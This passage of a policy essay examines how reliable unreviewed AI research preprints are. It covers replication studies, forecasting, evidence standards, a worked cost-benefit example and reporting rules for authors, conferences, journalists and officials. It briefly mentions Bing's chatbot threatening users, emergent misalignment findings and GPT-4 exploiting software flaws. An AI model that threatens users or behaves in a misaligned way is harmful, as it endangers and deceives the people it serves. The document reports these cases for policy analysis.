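Studies in medicine and biology come closer to that comparison. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals published in the first months of COVID-19. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Only one of the 184 papers contradicted its preprint. More than half slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion.

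Clinical trial preprints are also revised often, but their conclusions rarely change. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found a substantial difference between the preprint and the published version in 65 of 119 trials, often in the results for the main outcome, but the conclusion changed in only two. *An evaluation of the preprints* found that, of 60 papers on mpox, 73% changed some aspect of their methods and 42% highlighted different results in the abstract.

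Every such study leaves out the preprints that no journal published, so these figures don't prove that preprints are nearly as good as journal articles. Rejecting bad papers may be the most useful thing reviewers do. Brierley's sample was especially narrow, because only 3% to 4% of recent preprints had reached a journal by the cut-off date. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* acknowledges the same gap, though it found that published and unpublished trials had generally similar characteristics. A conclusion may also stay the same through review because reviewers missed a mistake.

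Not all the changes were due to reviewers, either. Brierley and colleagues point out that authors also revise after getting comments from colleagues or doing more work themselves, and that some post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed it.

The 7.2% and 17.2% figures may not hold for AI, for several reasons. A medical trial usually has a main outcome that its researchers fixed in advance, which limits how much its conclusion can change. AI researchers can often run another experiment in an afternoon, so reviewers can ask for more, as *Nature*'s did with emergent misalignment, though conferences allow less repeated revision than journals. An AI result can also be correct in both versions but out of date by the second because a company has released a new model, a problem that a medical finding about a virus is unlikely to have. The AI figures could be higher or lower, and only a direct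 comparison would show which.

### Whether specialists can predict what will replicate

Officials can't wait for someone to repeat every study, so it would help if specialists could predict which findings will replicate. Researchers have tested whether they can, using surveys and prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability that it will.

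In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined four such projects covering 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters did clearly better than chance but were too optimistic, expecting about 63% of the findings to replicate when 49% did. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested claims that no journal had yet filtered, which made the test harder and closer to the problem here. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked panels of five language-processing researchers which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks.

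| Study | Forecasters | Correct | Score from always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues (103 findings) | Prediction markets | 73% | 50% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Surveys | 66% | 50% |
| Marcoci and colleagues (29 preprint claims) | Experienced participants | 61% | 66% |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Beginners | 69% | 66% |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Rule based on the original P value | 76% | 66% |
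| Wen and colleagues (45 pairs of ideas) | Panels of five experts | 49% | About 50% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on earlier results | 64% | About 50% |

The last column shows that 19 of the 29 preprint claims replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been more accurate than the experienced participants' predictions. A mechanical rule based only on the strength of the original statistical result did better than either group. With only 29 claims, none of these differences is very secure, but they don't support the idea that experienced readers can reliably identify sound preprints.

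Other results are more encouraging. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, small groups that held structured discussions of each claim got 84% right, although they judged only 25 claims. SCORE's two human methods reached 76% and 78% by their best measures. Subject knowledge may matter less than expected. When forecasting how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial, the virologists were further off than the superforecasters.

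Wen's experts were not predicting replication, and their score differed from the fine-tuned model's by only seven pairs out of 45. Still, this is the only one of these tests that used AI research, and the experts did no better than chance. Automated forecasts of replication are improving. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports on a public competition that scores each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better and answering "50%" every time earns 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, and nearly all did in the second.

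### How far corrections travel

When a finding fails, the people who believed it need to find out. In the best-known study of whether they do, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that large replication projects had tested. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure to replicate.

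A correction may also reach different readers than the original finding did. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and others of the research that US congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. If AI policy is similarly divided, a refutation that one side cites often might rarely appear in the other side's documents.

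No comparable count seems to exist for AI safety papers, and the cases provide only anecdotes, such as the company that repeated the 80% ransomware figure four days after MIT took the paper down. Comments on preprint servers are little help, because only 28 of Brierley's 184 preprints had received any.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply in countries with high public debt. Other economists found errors in the paper's calculations only after politicians had used it to argue for spending cuts. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use the episode as a warning for AI policy, and relay an argument that the paper supported a 2012 European treaty limiting debt to 60% of GDP. But the EU had already adopted that limit in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so the paper at most lent support to an existing rule.

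People who cite a refutation can also overstate it. NTIA relied mainly on RAND's inconclusive study of chatbots and biological weapons, but wrote that current models offered no uplift.

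## When to act on an unreviewed finding, and by what rules

Companies, reporters and officials used most of the seven findings before anyone had tested them independently. This was plainly a mistake with the ransomware figure. But Anthropic strengthened its biology safeguards in May 2025 before it knew whether its new model needed them, and the first large laboratory trial came out nine months later. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to act before findings are tested, and researchers disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should demand.

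### How much proof to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that policymakers who demand too much evidence will neglect certain risks. One reason is that companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on a new kind of disaster until it happens. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such gaps by calling for more research whenever regulation was close.

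Casper and colleagues separate rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient limits what a company can sell, while a nutrition labeling rule only makes it disclose the contents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had adopted one. They call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but give no estimate of what all 15 would cost.

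Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence of the risk. They also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, so they too wanted policy to produce evidence as well as use it. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for giving regulators no particular role in producing evidence, and for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies. Both groups would still ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting rule, but neither specifies how much more.

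Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams would start by having AI researchers register their hypotheses in advance, use larger samples and publish negative results, so that policymakers have fewer unreliable papers to sort through. As a warning, they cite a large cancer biology project that managed to repeat only 50 of 193 experiments and found effects that were on average 85% smaller than the originals. They accept that AI governance has to react to events, so they aren't asking governments to wait. But better research habits take years to spread, so they don't help an official who has to decide next month.

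The tobacco precedent supports them too, because weak evidence can delay a rule as well as prompt one. Tran and colleagues cite Hemmerich and others, who found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more on unreviewed and conflicted sources than supporters did.

### The "Gold Standard" order

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that turns the demand for better evidence into instructions for US federal agencies. It lists nine qualities that science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies must document uncertainties, and may rely on "overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent.

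According to the Center for Open Science's *COS Statement on “Restoring Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025), a single study rarely if ever meets all nine of the order's criteria. The order also sets no standard for non-scientific information, so an official could reject an imperfect study and then rely on ideology. The Active Site trial, for example, is the best evidence on whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory, but it is an unreviewed preprint, and one of its funders represents the companies that made the models. An agency that excluded it would have to rely on something worse.

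The order can also support a more sensible approach, because another provision tells agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Peer review is only one consideration, alongside study design, fitness for purpose, replicability and transparency, so a good preprint counts as evidence. Much therefore depends on who interprets the order, which puts a senior political appointee in charge of each agency's handling of alleged violations.

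That provision drew the most criticism. Nature (2025) reported that nearly 4,900 scientists and others had signed an open letter against the order. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) describes the debate that followed in the journal *Science*. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner wrote that appointees could now override government scientists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the order as a return to established principles but did not directly answer the objection about enforcement. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor, thought critics were right to fear misuse, but also blamed scientists for responding slowly and defensively to misconduct.

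The order also doesn't define "reproducible". *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, uses the word to mean testing a hypothesis successfully by several methods. Many computer scientists use it to mean getting the same result from the original code and data. A preprint could easily meet one definition and fail the other, so a rule that requires reproducibility has to specify which definition applies.

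The order may not govern much of the evidence on AI and weapons, because the head of the agency decides how far it applies to national security functions.

### What one study is worth

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose, for example, that specialists think an effect has a 30% chance of being real, and then a preprint reports it. Suppose also that studies like this one report an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not.

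Among 1,000 such claims, 300 are true, and the studies report an effect for 240 of them. They also report an effect for 140 of the 700 false claims. The chance that a reported effect is real is therefore:

240 / (240 + 140) ≈ 63%

Suppose an independent team now repeats the work with a better design, which detects real effects just as often but gives a false alarm only 10% of the time. It would confirm 192 of the 240 true claims and 14 of the 140 false ones, so a claim that passes both tests has a 93% chance of being true. A claim that passes the first test but fails the replication has a 28% chance, slightly lower than before either test.

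Suppose lawmakers are considering two responses to an unreviewed claim. A reporting rule would cost $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm a year if the claim is true. Lawmakers could repeal it at any time. Replacing vulnerable equipment would cost an unrecoverable $80 million and prevent $100 million of harm if the claim is true. Neither response would do any good if the claim is false.

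| Evidence so far | Chance that the claim is true | Expected net benefit of the reporting rule, per year | Expected net benefit of new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −$0.5 million | −$50 million |
| One positive study | 63% | +$1.2 million | −$17 million |
| Positive study and successful replication | 93% | +$2.7 million | +$13 million |
| Positive study and failed replication | 28% | −$0.6 million | −$52 million |

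One study is enough to justify adopting the reporting rule but not buying the equipment. If the replication fails, lawmakers can repeal the rule, having spent $2 million for each year it was in force, but they could not recover the $80 million spent on equipment.

The replication has a 54% chance of succeeding (206 of 380). If it does, the equipment becomes worth buying, with an expected gain of about $13 million. The replication is therefore worth about $7 million, provided that waiting for it does little harm. For comparison, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

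Real decisions are less tidy, mostly because nobody knows the rates. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If specialists had given the claim only a 5% chance, one positive study would raise it to 17%, and the successful replication would then raise it to 63%. The second study has to be independent, because if it uses the same flawed data or scoring program, it may repeat the first study's mistake. Ten papers that cite one experiment add no evidence to it. The probability also applies only to what the researchers tested, so a 63% probability for a claim about written attack plans doesn't carry over to a claim about laboratory work.

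Weaker evidence can justify action when the possible harm is very large. If the $80 million would prevent $100 billion of damage, it is worth spending at a probability of just 0.08%. But the same arithmetic would justify precautions against almost any disaster someone can imagine, so officials still have to compare the evidence for the different dangers competing for the same money.

### Rules for authors

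Pre-registration means publicly recording a hypothesis, and the test for it, before collecting the data. The Active Site trial pre-registered its main outcome. The practice can matter a lot. In the emergent misalignment work, the rate of misaligned answers was far lower on the questions the team had fixed in advance than on those it picked afterwards. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists found that pre-registration added stress and lengthened projects but still recommended it. AI conferences don't require it.

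Pre-registration suits slow trials better than quick experiments, because a researcher who can test a model in an afternoon could see the result before registering the hypothesis. It is also little use for an unexpected discovery, though the team can register the follow-up study.

It is easier to state a claim's scope, which takes a few sentences and perhaps makes the abstract less exciting. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking whether what someone claims matches what they tested. They apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that some developers use as evidence of scientific reasoning. They judge that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but doesn't establish general reasoning, which would require testing other kinds of problem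 and other subjects. In the seven cases, the best guide to whether a claim held up was also how closely it matched what had been measured.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a more detailed standard for company reports. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including how many questions the test has, who graded the answers, which version of the model took it and how well people did on it. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28.

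Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. They counted the criteria that each report met at least partly:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
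| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Every report completely failed the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

Such details can reverse the impression a reader gets. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older model o1, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier version with one correct choice per question. When the test's makers required every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained how it might affect the result. (The makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report.)

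A company could add many of the missing details quickly, because they are already in the paper that introduced the test. There is less evidence that the standard works, since the three reports came out before it did and comparing them with it shows only what they left out. McCaslin also helped write both papers. The first version of the standard doesn't cover uplift trials, which are the more informative kind of test.

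### Rules for conferences

An Oxford team proposes that NeurIPS require more from papers about the safety of leading models. Under the plan of Vishwarupe and colleagues, authors would submit an inventory of their safety claims. For each one, they would name the materials a reader needs to check it, the version of the model, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. They would also assign it to one of three tiers:

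| Tier | Who can examine the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the team | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

Most authors would spend only minutes on the form because their papers make no such claims, but the rest might need several hours. The confidential panel of five to seven people would take the most work. It would start in the second year with at most five papers per conference, out of more than 20,000 submissions.

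The controlled tier could have helped assess the claim that GPT-4 can exploit known software flaws. A panel could have read the Illinois team's unpublished logs in private and counted the exploits that the agent found online. This would have worked only if the team had submitted the paper to NeurIPS. System cards rarely go through any conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the prestige of NeurIPS to attract companies, but that may be optimistic, because a company can publish the same claim on its own website right away.

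Nobody has tested the proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that other conferences copied NeurIPS's earlier reproducibility checklist, but the spread of such forms doesn't show that they make papers more accurate. A complete form can still contain a mistake. In their own made-up example of an inventory, training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

Conferences could also do more to reward corrections. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) call for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish challenges to earlier papers in a prestigious venue. They include a sample submission criticising a paper ICLR had selected for one of its 2025 talks. NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its position-paper track and has since done something similar. Its *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge,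 which began in 2018, would become an official track of the 2026 conference, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the new track as an experiment.

The conference track for refutations will take time from reviewers, who are already scarce, and critics can be wrong too. Its benefit depends on whether people notice the results. Later citations seldom mention a failed replication, so the original paper also needs a prominent link to the refutation. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month discourages short critiques, since each one now uses up a submission.

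### Rules for journalists and officials

The simplest rule for a journalist is to say when a study is unreviewed. This takes one word, but it helps little on its own. *PAUSE* correctly called the MIT essay study a preprint but still overstated its evidence for a lasting effect. Describing the test is more useful. A reporter could have described the GPT-4 result in a sentence no longer than the headlines: with access to the web, the model exploited 13 of 15 flaws the researchers had chosen.

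Getting comment from an outside specialist takes a few hours, which is a long time if a rival might publish first. It works best when the specialist knows the paper's subject rather than its method, as the materials paper showed. A security researcher who tracked ransomware groups could likewise have challenged the 80% figure before the trade press repeated it.

Officials could record the state of the evidence whenever they rely on a finding. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes two models for this. Health policymakers score evidence using a system called GRADE, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties its wording to fixed ranges of likelihood. The International AI Safety Report takes a less formal approach, with sources chosen for their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views.

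An AI agency could start by adding one line to each finding it cites, saying how many independent studies exist, which models they tested, whether anyone has reviewed or repeated them, and when this was last checked. If NTIA had followed its claim of no uplift with "one small trial of written plans, early 2024", readers would have seen how little evidence supported it. Keeping this record would take staff time, and a political appointee might use it as an excuse to discard inconvenient work. The IPCC shows that governments will accept a careful statement of uncertainty, but it has published only six main assessments in 37 years, and AI evidence can go out of date in months.

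Governments can also pay for replications, which is the most direct remedy. In the worked example, a replication is worth several times what the Active Site trial cost. But to replicate a finding quickly enough, an agency would need researchers and contracts ready before the next alarming preprint appears, and it would sometimes pay to confirm what everyone already believed.

Finally, a rule that rests on early evidence should have a review date, so that a measure adopted because it was reversible doesn't become permanent by neglect. California, for example, reviews its definition of a frontier model every year. But review dates make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken the rule. Regulators may also leave a rule unchanged when they have the power to revise it, as the European Commission had done with its compute threshold as of October 2026.

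### Findings too dangerous to publish

Publishing some of the most important evidence in full would help attackers. STREAM lets a company withhold sensitive details if an outside party confirms them. Vishwarupe and colleagues would rely on a confidential panel that excludes anyone who has worked with the authors in the previous five years. Casper and colleagues would have developers give governments the full documents and publish redacted versions.

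All three arrangements depend on a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked with the companies they would examine. Even so, any of the three is better than asking the public to trust a company's summary.

When not even a confidential reviewer can see the materials behind a finding, a warning should be treated differently from a reassurance. A company that keeps its tests private and concludes that its model is safe is asking for permission to sell it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues are right that such a claim should not justify a release. A private warning can justify a minor, temporary precaution while a government laboratory tries to confirm it, because a false alarm would then do little harm. It should not justify a permanent restriction, since a company could use a secret warning to keep out competitors.

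### A checklist for one case

In April 2024, an official who had just read that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of known software flaws could have asked these questions:

| Question | Answer in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers test? | GPT-4, with web access and a description of each flaw, on 15 flaws they had chosen |
| Does the claim go further? | Yes; the title refers to AI agents and known flaws in general |
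| Which comparison is missing? | The same test without web access |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Not fully; the team published no code, prompts or logs |
| Has anyone repeated it? | No |
| How soon could it be out of date? | Within months, as companies release new models |
| What would a response cost, and can anyone undo it? | Faster patching is cheap; restricting new models is expensive and could last for years |
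| What would change the decision? | A test without web access |

These answers support telling government offices to install security updates sooner, which was good advice whether or not GPT-4 had copied its exploits. They don't support restricting the release of new models. Before considering restrictions, the official could have asked a government laboratory to run the missing test. At the preprint's average of $3.52 a run, five attempts at each of the 15 flaws would have cost $264, though the laboratory would also have had to rebuild the agent and the test systems.
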